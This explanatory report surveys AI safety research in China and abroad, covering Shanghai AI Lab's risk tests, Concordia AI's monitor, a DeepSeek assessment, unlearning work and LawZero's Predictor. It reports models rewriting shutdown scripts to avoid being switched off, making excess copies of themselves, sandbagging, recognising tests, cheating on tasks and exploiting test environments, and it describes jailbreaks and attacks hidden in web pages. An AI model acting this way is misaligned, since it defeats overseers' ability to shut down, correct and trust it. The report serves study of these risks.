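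Despite their quarrel over motives, the two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, though neither agreed to slow down. In November, Trump said the two leaders had also agreed on "joint guardrails".

### Political content rules

China's rules on what chatbots may say have a separate aim, even though officials use *anquan* for both. Since 2023, public generative AI products have had to follow core socialist values and avoid content that undermines the state or its image. Companies must register their algorithms before release, and Sacks says the review mainly checks compliance with censorship rules. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Kimi K3 about Xi and the events of 4 June 1989. The model suggested changing the subject, but answered a question about Trump directly and in detail.

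These rules affect company testing most. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use overlapping methods, but foreign tests put more emphasis on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese tests on whether a model follows domestic laws, policies and values. Lee argues that a regulatory violation over political content is usually a more immediate worry for a Chinese company than a distant catastrophe. A small safety team may have little time left for anything the regulator doesn't check.

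However, the rules don't explain every change in Chinese testing. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. An update a year later reported only on hallucinations (false answers), according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding. Hallucinations are as much a commercial problem as a political one. CAICT later tested whether coding models would help with cyberattacks.

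University research on frontier risks seems less affected. The number of papers on these risks is growing quickly, and Lee describes a Chinese research community that is real but less powerful. Some techniques also serve both political censorship and the prevention of dangerous misuse. For example, TC260 describes an attack in which a user tricks a model into producing illegal information, which could include banned political writing or instructions for a weapon. A better filter might stop either. A high refusal rate in a Chinese safety test therefore means little unless one knows which requests the model refused.

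Models from outside China also refuse political requests. According to HRIC, Meta's Oversight Board asked ten leading models from several countries for political criticism. The refusal rate was 34 percent when a request concerned a restrictive country and 14 percent when it concerned a more permissive one. Training data and company caution may therefore bring some of the same limits to models abroad without any order from Beijing.

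### Culture, incentives and recent events

Some explanations trace the differences to culture. In a Daoist version, people and machines belong to one natural order, so a thinking machine seems less alien. In a Confucian version, a proper hierarchy can give even a powerful machine a place and duties. Westerners, by contrast, supposedly inherit religious stories about the end of the world. An AI-generated summary that The Straits Times printed above the New York Times article contrasts a Chinese view of AI as part of nature with an apocalyptic Western view. The introduction to a translation of Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, calls the American pursuit of superintelligence "messianic".

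Confucian and Daoist traditions cannot fully explain the difference, because they are more than two thousand years old, while Chinese official language on AI risk moved from a distant possibility to a threat to human survival in just over two years. Huang Tiejun was already writing about self-improving machines in 2015. A Chinese philosophy paper, *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), describes superintelligence as a "novel Other" and an existential challenge, which does not suggest easy harmony with nature. Trump and Amodei draw opposite conclusions about AI risk despite living in the same country.

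Culture could still have a weaker influence. It might affect how quickly ordinary people accept an idea that officials have already adopted, though official documents offer little evidence of that. Officials may also have borrowed some of their language from abroad, since CAICT cites German and American research. Science fiction could matter too. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, thinks people building AI in the West were shaped by the novels they read when young, though Schneider's examples are stories of a happy future.

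Chinese agencies' views of AI risk also reflect their duties and incentives. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC are responsible for political order, so they look for threats to it. The planning and industry ministries have little reason to dwell on a remote danger because they have to spread AI through the economy. Their adoption targets for agents and smart devices are more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC keeps its influence through yearly updates to the framework, which gives it a reason to describe new risks. Qian suggests that resources shape even forecasts, since China has fewer advanced chips but a deep robotics supply chain.

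Climate policy offers a precedent. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, recalls that Chinese leaders once resisted binding limits on emissions, and that some commentators called climate change a Western plot to hold China back. In 2006, a national assessment that took twelve government agencies four years found that warming already threatened the country's food supply. Chan says that talk of a plot ended after 2011, when clean technology became central to the five-year plan, though censorship may have helped. Chinese leaders had come to see climate change as their own problem, even though the country's culture had not changed much.

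Incentives can't explain the timing of the latest shift. The main ministries' duties changed little between November 2025, when CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, and a year later, when *Qiushi* warned about human survival. During that year, an American agent broke out of its test, Chinese models came much closer to the frontier, and Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment in August. Sacks observes that Chinese rules often follow incidents at home, so a serious accident with a Chinese model could change official priorities faster than any foreign warning. It would also make Eric Xu's developers feel risks they have not yet felt.

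## Which methods Chinese safety researchers use

Chinese researchers mostly study frontier risks by putting language models through structured tests, many of which come from the United States or Britain. Some study the internal workings of models or try to remove dangerous knowledge from them. Two proposals, the "AI-45° law" and "super co-alignment", set out general principles for making very advanced AI safe. These proposals are the most likely to contain an approach fundamentally different from American and British work.

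### Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests

In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models to see how close they were to becoming too dangerous to release. Eight were Chinese, nine American and one French. Its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents.

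The lab used a framework it had written with Concordia AI. For each danger, researchers describe the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities the model would need to cause harm. They then set a red line at an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line as an early warning. A developer whose model crosses the red line should suspend development or deployment. If the model crosses only the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control its release. Developers can release models that cross neither line as usual and keep monitoring them.

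In the persuasion test, people discussed a proposal with a model that was trying to change their minds, and the lab measured how far their opinions moved. The lab set the yellow line at a 60 percent success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate, at 63 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b had the lowest, at about 41 percent. When OpenAI's o4-mini replaced the person, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 94 percent of the time. The lab concluded that models are easier to persuade than people and can't simply stand in for them.

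Even so, the lab put most models in the yellow zone for persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model it names as crossing into that zone in tests with people, while nearly all the models did so in tests against o4-mini. Most of the yellow ratings therefore depend on using o4-mini as a substitute for people, which the lab had warned about.

According to the lab's summary, no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, though DeepSeek-R1 fell below the safety threshold in one of the two research experiments. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, except for some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. For biological and chemical weapons, the lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. Several models were better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols,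 with o4-mini scoring 45 percent and the experts 38 percent.

The lab proposed its yellow lines after seeing the results, so they aren't independent standards that the models had to meet. Its finding that no model crossed a red line is also much weaker than it sounds. The lab concedes that its methods can't properly measure the red lines for cyberattacks, persuasion or uncontrolled research. For weapons, it used question sets instead of uplift studies with people, though it considers uplift studies the most direct measure.

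### Honesty and hidden abilities

To test for deception, Shanghai AI Lab used MASK, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Testers first ask a neutral question to find out what a model believes, and then put it under pressure to say something else. The honesty score is

matching statements / cases with a clear belief and a clear statement.

A model can be honest and still be wrong. QwQ-32b, an Alibaba reasoning model, scored 64 percent for honesty but 39 percent for accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94 percent for honesty and DeepSeek-V3 45 percent. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored 56 percent, while the model with 405 billion scored 71 percent.

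The lab also tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. It told models to aim for a particular score on general-knowledge questions and measured how far their scores were from the target. Suppose the lab tells a model that normally scores 80 percent to aim for 25. If the model scores 25, the gap is zero, which the lab treats as a bad sign. If it ignores the instruction and scores 80, the gap is 55 points, which the lab counts as safe.

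When testers asked the models to aim for specific scores below their normal ones, DeepSeek-V3 missed the targets by 11 points on average and QwQ-32b by 56. Because the models were told to underperform, these results are better evidence of which models could hide their abilities than of which ones would. The lab found that models that follow instructions well tend to be more susceptible, which also suggests that the test partly measures how well models follow instructions.

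### Borrowed tools and foreign counterparts

Much of the lab's testing material came from abroad. It ran its biology tests in UK AISI's Inspect software, and its cyberattack tests included Stanford's CyBench. In one persuasion experiment, the models argued over California ballot measures that OpenAI had collected, including one on employee benefits for app-based drivers.

The lab also built its own set of simulated attacks, PACEbench. In the hardest, an attacker has to break into one network and use it to reach another. A few models got through the first stage, but none reached the second network.

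The closest American counterpart is the safety policy that a company writes for its own models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which a developer should halt development and deployment if its safeguards can't manage the risks. Shanghai AI Lab's rule for its red zone is similar. The main difference is that the lab mostly tested other developers' models, whose release it could not stop.

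UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry, biology, cyberattacks and autonomy. It also compares models with human experts, and reports that the models now outperform experts with doctorates at fixing problems in laboratory experiments. The British and Chinese testers therefore reached similar conclusions about biology.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us." The newsletter *china chatbot 26* replies that the Chinese internet regulator's tests for models largely check for alignment with the Party's definitions of safety. That objection applies less to Shanghai AI Lab, because none of its seven areas covers political content.

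### Would a model copy itself?

Shanghai AI Lab also tested whether a model would copy itself without being told to, whereas earlier studies had mainly tested whether models could. In this test, a model ran an online service on a cluster of computers, with instructions to keep the service healthy. When too many requests arrived, the model could start more copies of itself to share the work.

The researchers gave each model ten attempts. They recorded whether it checked the service, decided to act, launched a copy and solved the problem, and also whether it launched more copies than the task required. They combined the results into a score:

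safety = 1 − *R* × (0.5 × *E* + 0.5 × *N*).

Here *R* is the share of attempts in which the model copied itself, *E* is the share in which it made too many copies, and *N* is the total number of copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A model that always copies itself (*R* = 1), makes too many copies in six attempts out of ten (*E* = 0.6) and has an *N* of 0.8 scores 0.3. A model that never copies itself scores 1, even if it is too weak to detect that the service is failing.

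Three Alibaba models copied themselves in every attempt and often made too many copies. Anthropic's models scored better on safety despite being more capable. In a later Shanghai AI Lab study with two such scenarios, more than half of 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

The second scenario also appears in an update to the lab's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). An automated process kept shutting down the model's copies, so the service could survive only if the model set up a separate installation. The results table has 21 entries, some of which are the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. The model launched at least one copy in 18 entries but set up the separate installation at least once in only seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet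 without extended reasoning set it up most often, in 70 percent of attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20 percent and had the highest count of excess copies. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, although the update tests 13 newer ones for other risks.

The behaviour the researchers measured is fairly ordinary, though they describe the models as facing "existential threats". A human engineer would also add copies to an overloaded service, and in the second scenario the instructions made the service's survival the model's primary mission. Launching far more copies than necessary is better evidence of a problem, since it uses up resources that other services need.

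The test also uses the word "copy" loosely. The lab's definition of self-replication includes copying a model's parameters, but the American companies' closed models were accessed through an outside connection. Copying Claude in this test meant copying the program that calls it, while the parameters stayed with Anthropic. The agents also had the tools they needed to launch copies. The results are therefore evidence of how carelessly a model might expand when it has permission, but they provide little evidence about whether it would break into other computers to survive.

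UK AISI tests the abilities a model would need to act dangerously on its own. In its tests, models can finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from under 5 percent in late 2023. The Shanghai design also tests what might prompt a model to use such abilities.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests new models at intervals for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, because a one-off test can't show whether risks are rising across the industry. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the first report, which covered 15 developers in late 2025.

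Concordia AI scores each model's capability with tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and its safety with tests of whether it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its safeguards and answers honestly. A model's Risk Index rises with its capability score and falls with its safety score, so a very capable model that reliably refuses harmful requests can have a lower index than a weaker one that complies with them.

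In the year before the first report, the highest Risk Index so far rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks. This measure tracks the riskiest model to date, so it can't fall even if most new models are safer. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier and then safer in every area except loss of control. Reasoning models scored much higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety, so greater capability explains most of their added risk.

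The loss-of-control figures are the hardest to interpret. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, since a dishonest model might misrepresent what it can do. Only four models scored above 80 on the MASK honesty benchmark, and 30 percent scored below 50. But a model that lies under pressure won't necessarily resist shutdown, and developers may need different measures to prevent each.

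In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. After version 2.0 of the platform came out in July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. A rise is unsurprising given how quickly models improved, but the new version may also have introduced new tests, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction.

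Most of the benchmarks named in the first report are American. They include CyBench; a Meta test of whether models can exploit software flaws; and StrongReject, a Berkeley measure of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). One exception is SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University, which Concordia AI used to measure how often models refuse harmful biology questions. Only 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the questions.

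The American company Gray Swan runs a similar service, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results for 78 model releases on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan writes its own questions and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. Public benchmarks are easier for other researchers to check, but a model may have seen the answers.

### A paid test of DeepSeek

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a more detailed assessment of one model. The testers agreed their fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise their findings. They compared the model with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and judged its dangerous capabilities to be lower than those of the leading models in all five areas they tested.

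The testers also ran the model with and without additional protections, called guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. The results without guardrails matter too, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its developer's guardrails.

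However, the model often recognised that it was in a test, especially on two American benchmarks, one about shutdown and the other about harmful behaviour by agents. Concordia AI therefore advises caution about these results. It is unclear whether they make the model look safer or less safe than it is, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or might treat the shutdown as a puzzle to solve.

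The testers used only DeepSeek's online interface, so they could see how the model behaved but not whether it represented the shutdown as a threat, a trick question or an obstacle to its task. Researchers could investigate that by examining the model's internal states.

In November 2026, Concordia AI also published guidance for open-weight models with Zhipu, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Zhipu, so Zhipu helped write guidance that applies to its own products.

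According to *ChinAI #351*, companies register their models with the state-backed academy CAICT, which tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results. Concordia AI reports that CAICT has expanded its benchmark to include frontier risks. A certificate can help a company sell its model, but it gives outside researchers less information than a breakdown of the results would.

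### Agents that learn to cheat

DeepSeek has taken measures against reward hacking. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab have studied a related problem, in which an agent learns bad habits from its own experience after release.

An agent with a memory can look up what worked before. A sales agent, for example, might find that customers who heard exaggerated promises bought more. If it judges success by sales, it may start to exaggerate routinely, even though its developer never rewarded exaggeration in training. Liu and colleagues call such changes "misevolution". They found that agents readily picked up shortcuts from records of earlier tasks, reused unsafe tools they had made, and failed to spot dangers in other people's code.

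The researchers then added reminders to behave safely, which helped in some cases, including the sales scenario. But most leading models kept cheating or reusing unsafe tools at rates the researchers considered significant. They have not found a defence that works reliably in every situation they tested.

Not every experiment found that agents got worse. The same team let agents built with OpenClaw read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and change the file that holds their core instructions. It then gave four Chinese models a rewritten file and tested them against 30 attacks hidden in web pages.

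| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The numbers are small, and two of the four improvements are a difference of one attack each. All four models also used the file that MiniMax-M2.1 had rewritten, so the experiment doesn't show how the other three would have changed themselves. The researchers note that many popular posts on Moltbook were about security, which may have made the agents more careful. A forum full of bad advice could have had the opposite effect.

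Gray Swan measures cheating more directly, by recording how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent of runs. Gray Swan's method is a better guide to how a new model behaves on its first day, while the Shanghai experiments are better suited to agents that keep learning. Concordia AI similarly checked the logs of its DeepSeek tests and found that the model sometimes searched for answers directly or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

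### Removing knowledge and reading internal states

Chinese developers who release open-weight models can't rely on blocking harmful requests, so some researchers try to change the model itself. *AI Safety in China #23* describes a method from Peking University and Tsinghua that erases dangerous knowledge from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it produces while processing text.

Earlier unlearning methods tend to suppress knowledge by training a model to do badly on a subject. The new method uses a projection, which discards part of the information in each list of numbers. For example, one projection turns both (3, 4) and (3, 7) into (3, 0), so nobody can recover the second number from the result. The researchers tried to remove school science from some models and knowledge relevant to weapons from others, and they report better results than with alternative methods. They tested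 the models on ScienceQA and WMDP, both American benchmarks.

They also say that retraining can't recover the erased information. This claim is plausible for information in the altered hidden states but may be too strong for an open-weight model, because a skilled user could remove the projection or teach the model the same facts from new documents. American and British researchers who work on unlearning face the same difficulty.

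A team at South China University of Technology trains a model to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as instructions for making coffee when someone asks about a bomb. If an attacker then retrains the model to give dangerous answers, the retraining also damages its general ability to follow instructions, making it less useful to the attacker. The defence doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

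Researchers at Zhejiang University built a database that links harmful and safe proteins through their biological properties, and used it to steer protein-design models towards safe designs. A separate team from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang, Stanford and Princeton tested the safeguards of protein models with 429 known toxins and viral proteins. In the worst case, attacks succeeded about 70 percent of the time.

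Interpretability researchers try to locate such knowledge, or the mechanisms that control its use. Safe-SAIL, from Renmin University, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as violence or deception, and researchers can check which features are active when a model gives an unsafe answer. Anthropic helped popularise this technique, and its interpretability team is the closest American counterpart.

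In related work, a team at Zhejiang University studies what happens inside a model during a jailbreak. Researchers at Hangzhou Dianzi University and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio examine whether a model's internal representation of the truth flips when it is told to deceive. American researchers could have done either project with much the same tools.

### The AI-45° law

Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests follow a principle from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper by researchers at the lab and Tsinghua. They argue that developers should raise safety and capability together. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, on which AI would progress along a 45-degree line. Despite its name, the law is a recommendation and doesn't describe how AI develops.

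The researchers add a "causal ladder" to organise safety research, adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's ladder runs from noticing that two things occur together, to predicting the effect of an action, to imagining what would have happened otherwise. The researchers also define five levels of trustworthy AI, for perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A system that recognises objects reliably might meet the first level but still be unfit to act on its own.

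The 45-degree line has a mathematical problem, because safety and capability have no common unit. If a model gains ten points on a capability test and ten on a safety test, each marked out of 100, it has moved at 45 degrees. If the testers mark safety out of 10 instead, the same model has gained only one point on safety, and the line is almost flat. Developers could agree on scales, but the angle would then depend on which tests they chose.

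The position paper sets out a programme, and experiments came later. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report plots each model's capability against its safety. More capable models tended to be less safe in persuasion, but there was no simple relationship in self-replication. These graphs can show which models fall short of the principle, but not whether following it is the best way to develop AI.

The lab has also trained a model called SafeWork-R1, which its developers describe as "coevolving safety and intelligence". A direct test of this principle would compare two versions of such a model, one that learns safety and capability together and one that becomes equally capable first and learns safety afterwards. If the first version were safer under attack, that would be evidence for the principle.

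American companies already have policies based on an idea similar to the AI-45° law, promising stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. METR describes policies that specify when a developer must test a model and when it must stop. These policies set thresholds, while the AI-45° law calls for continuous balance, but the difference is small in practice because Shanghai AI Lab also uses thresholds.

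### Super co-alignment

Yi Zeng's proposal is further from standard alignment research. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) doubt that imposing fixed human values on AI much more capable than people would be enough to keep it safe. They think humans and AI should shape shared values together and keep adapting to one another.

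Under the proposal, people would keep the final say over important decisions and use automated tools to find and correct mistakes. The AI would also develop its own motives for behaving well by understanding itself, empathizing with others and reflecting on its actions. It could then protect people in situations nobody had anticipated, without relying on a rule or a human supervisor.

The researchers' backgrounds help explain this emphasis. Many of them work at a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one is at a cognitive neuroscience laboratory at Beijing Normal University. Others are from Peking University, including Yaodong Yang, whose group does more conventional alignment research.

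The closest American counterpart is the "superalignment" programme that OpenAI announced in 2023 to find ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Zeng's laboratory in Beijing also has "superalignment" in its name. OpenAI treated human intentions as the target and studied how a weaker supervisor could enforce them, whereas under co-alignment the target could change.

Success is hard to measure because, when an AI and its users come to agree, they may have found better values together or the AI may have persuaded the users to accept its views. Shanghai AI Lab's persuasion tests suggest that such persuasion is possible. Researchers would need a way to tell the two apart, such as asking people who had no contact with the AI to judge the new values.

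Super co-alignment is a proposal without an experiment testing its central claim. Members of the same team have done more conventional work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark for frontier risks, and researchers at Zeng's institute have published a method that alters selected neurons to keep a model safe when someone retrains it. Neither shows whether an AI with something like empathy would remain safe as it became more capable. As a first test, researchers could train some agents with a model of other agents' feelings and others with ordinary rewards, then compare how they behave when they could cause harm that no rule forbids.

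### The six cases compared

| Case | Problem | Procedure | Evidence accepted | Origin of benchmarks and base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests | How close models are to dangerous thresholds | Question sets, persuasion experiments, simulated attacks and service failures | Scores compared with yellow lines | Many American benchmarks, British software and some tests from Shanghai; Chinese, American and French models |
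| Concordia AI's monitor and DeepSeek test | Whether risks are rising, and how well safeguards work | Repeated benchmark tests and jailbreaks | Risk Index; rates of unsafe behaviour | Mostly American benchmarks; models from several countries |
| Agents that learn to cheat | Whether agents pick up unsafe habits | Giving agents memories, tools and editable instructions | Rates of cheating and successful attacks | Tests from Shanghai; Chinese models in the Moltbook experiment |
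| Removing knowledge and reading internal states | How to erase dangerous knowledge or find it in a model | Projections, defensive training and sparse autoencoders | Benchmark results and patterns of internal activity | American benchmarks for unlearning; language and protein models |
| AI-45° law | How to keep safety level with capability | Position paper, later risk tests and a trained model | Argument; graphs of capability against safety | None in the position paper; later graphs reuse the risk tests |
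| Super co-alignment | How to align AI more capable than people | Proposal for shared values, oversight and empathy | Argument | None |

The first four cases use measurements familiar to American and British laboratories, and several use those laboratories' benchmarks or software. The most distinctive Chinese tests, which Shanghai AI Lab designed itself, cover self-replication and agents that change with experience. Super co-alignment differs most from American and British work in its aims and has the least experimental evidence.

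## Safety research outside the US, the UK and China

Outside the United States, the United Kingdom and China, continental Europe publishes the most AI safety research, broadly defined. ETO credits Germany, France and Italy with a combined 4,794 articles from 2019 to 2024, nearly twice the British total, though an article with German and Italian authors counts twice in that sum. India comes next, followed by Canada, Australia and Japan. Singapore and South Korea each published fewer articles than Japan, which had 931, but both are among the ten countries with the most highly cited articles (those in the most-cited tenth). Singapore has 165 of these, so at least 17 percent of its articles are highly cited, a higher proportion than in the United States. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten by either measure.

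Much of this research is engineering that few people would call alignment. The Technical University of Munich and the car-parts maker Bosch, for instance, contributed to as many as one in six of the German articles. Few of India's articles reach the top tenth by citations. The fact that most of them are recent doesn't explain this, because ETO ranks each year's articles separately.

Four smaller programmes use methods that may differ from the usual ones: LawZero in Montreal, a group at Charles University in Prague, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work in Israel, and the study of neural networks through singular learning theory, which researchers in Melbourne brought to alignment.

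### LawZero's predictor

Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors such as Open Philanthropy and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026).

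In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (more than US$200 million) from the Canadian and German governments, which is more than Coefficient Giving promised Resolution. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). LawZero had raised a little over US$35 million when The Logic reported a new grant in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect its research from government pressure, which may be harder now that two governments could supply most of its budget.

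In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace many alignment problems to how companies train chatbots. A chatbot first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Training on human feedback then favours answers that influence people over answers that are true. LawZero wants to build Scientist AI, a system that estimates whether statements are true without favouring any outcome.

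Developers first rewrite the training data so that most sentences become records of who claimed what and when. If a drug company's website said in 2024 that a drug was safe, the system learns that the company made this claim in 2024 and has to work out separately whether the claim is true. Developers reserve plain statements of fact for things like direct measurements and proofs, and for hypotheses whose truth the system must estimate.

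A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of a statement *y* in a context *x*, given the dataset *D*:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*).

The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would assign given certain prior beliefs and all the data. For difficult questions, a second component suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor uses its estimates of those to improve its answer.

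The Predictor's training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Suppose a bank is in trouble and a well-known AI forecasts that it will fail. Customers read the forecast, withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A system rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true could learn to make such forecasts. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so causing a bank run can't improve its score.

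Before releasing an answer, the system also estimates how likely a specified harm is if it answers (*p*₁) and if it stays silent (*p*₀). It withholds the answer if

log[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] > *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that its developers choose. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, the left-hand side is about 0.7 (with natural logarithms), so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would say nothing. The same check could block dangerous actions by other companies' agents. Patriquin reports that LawZero's first aim is to build a guardrail of this kind for existing models.

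Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that a Predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible Predictors do this, and training does not reward those that do. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required 20 particular errors, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰.

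A neural network's errors are rarely independent, though. One false belief about how a toxin spreads could make it underestimate the danger in hundreds of related answers. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data gives no sign of. The paper gives only a list of requirements for the tool that would rewrite the training data. LawZero has a detailed design and a conditional proof, but it hasn't yet shown that a full-scale system would work.

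LawZero also does more conventional experiments. LawZero's *Research* describes one in which researchers interfered with a language model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text. They either switched off part of the activity, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of interference. A model with this ability might be able to work out whether it is in training, and behave differently once training ends.

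LawZero grew out of Mila, the AI institute that Bengio also founded in Montreal. Ten of the sixteen people who wrote the paper on the Predictor work at LawZero, and the others include researchers at Berkeley, Oxford and Charles University. The older idea of a superintelligent "oracle" that only answers questions came largely from researchers elsewhere, who hoped to confine a finished system. LawZero contributed a way of training the system so that it is unlikely to develop any goals.

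Other Canadian projects are much smaller. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, gave the research organisation CIFAR C$27 million for safety research. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR spent C$2.4 million of this in 2025 on 12 projects, whose subjects included disinformation and companion chatbots. CIFAR says eight later projects cover topics such as Indigenous data sovereignty (who controls data about Indigenous peoples). Few of the specialist groups in Berkeley or London would count data sovereignty as AI safety.

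Four more projects are part of the British-led Alignment Project, each with C$165,000 for a year. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes work at the University of Alberta on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a model fails once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a failure. Bei Jiang, who leads the project, plans to adapt statistical tools that were designed for rare events and are seldom used in AI testing. A project at the University of Toronto will train models on simulated particle physics data, whose true structure is known, so that researchers can check whether a model has learned it.

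### Prague and the problem of many agents

The Prague group, at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, studies how many people, organisations and AI systems with different goals affect one another. Most alignment research is about one developer and one AI. But an AI might do exactly what a company's managers want and still help the company capture its regulator, in which case the developer would have solved one alignment problem and made another worse.

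The group also asks what it means to align an AI with someone whose wishes conflict with each other. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to quit. An AI could help with either, or it could remove the conflict by changing the smoker's wishes. The group would like a mathematical theory of how an agent relates to its own parts, such as a company to its staff, whereas game theory mostly describes relations between separate agents at the same level.

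Some alignment researchers think this approach neglects the hardest problem. They argue that a single very capable misaligned AI may cause human extinction, so conflicts between companies and governments hardly matter until someone can align such an AI. The Prague researchers reply that the problems affect one another. For instance, a persuasive AI could change the politics that govern its use.

Their best-known argument is that people could lose control without any AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on taxes from workers has to keep those workers reasonably content. If AI systems did most of the work and paid most of the tax, the state would have less reason to listen to its citizens, who would have fewer ways to put pressure on it. This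 could happen through a series of steps that each seemed sensible to the company or ministry taking them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and a similar scenario for leaving out details of the mechanisms involved. It notes that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. But people who saw their influence shrinking might vote, strike or pass laws before it was gone. Kulveit and colleagues also call for interventions like these, so the disagreement is partly about how likely people are to act in time.

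The group has tested one small part of the argument. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts about the same product or academic paper, one written by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked the models to choose. The models consistently favoured the AI-written version. If companies let AI agents choose suppliers or screen job applications, people who write their own text could be at a disadvantage.

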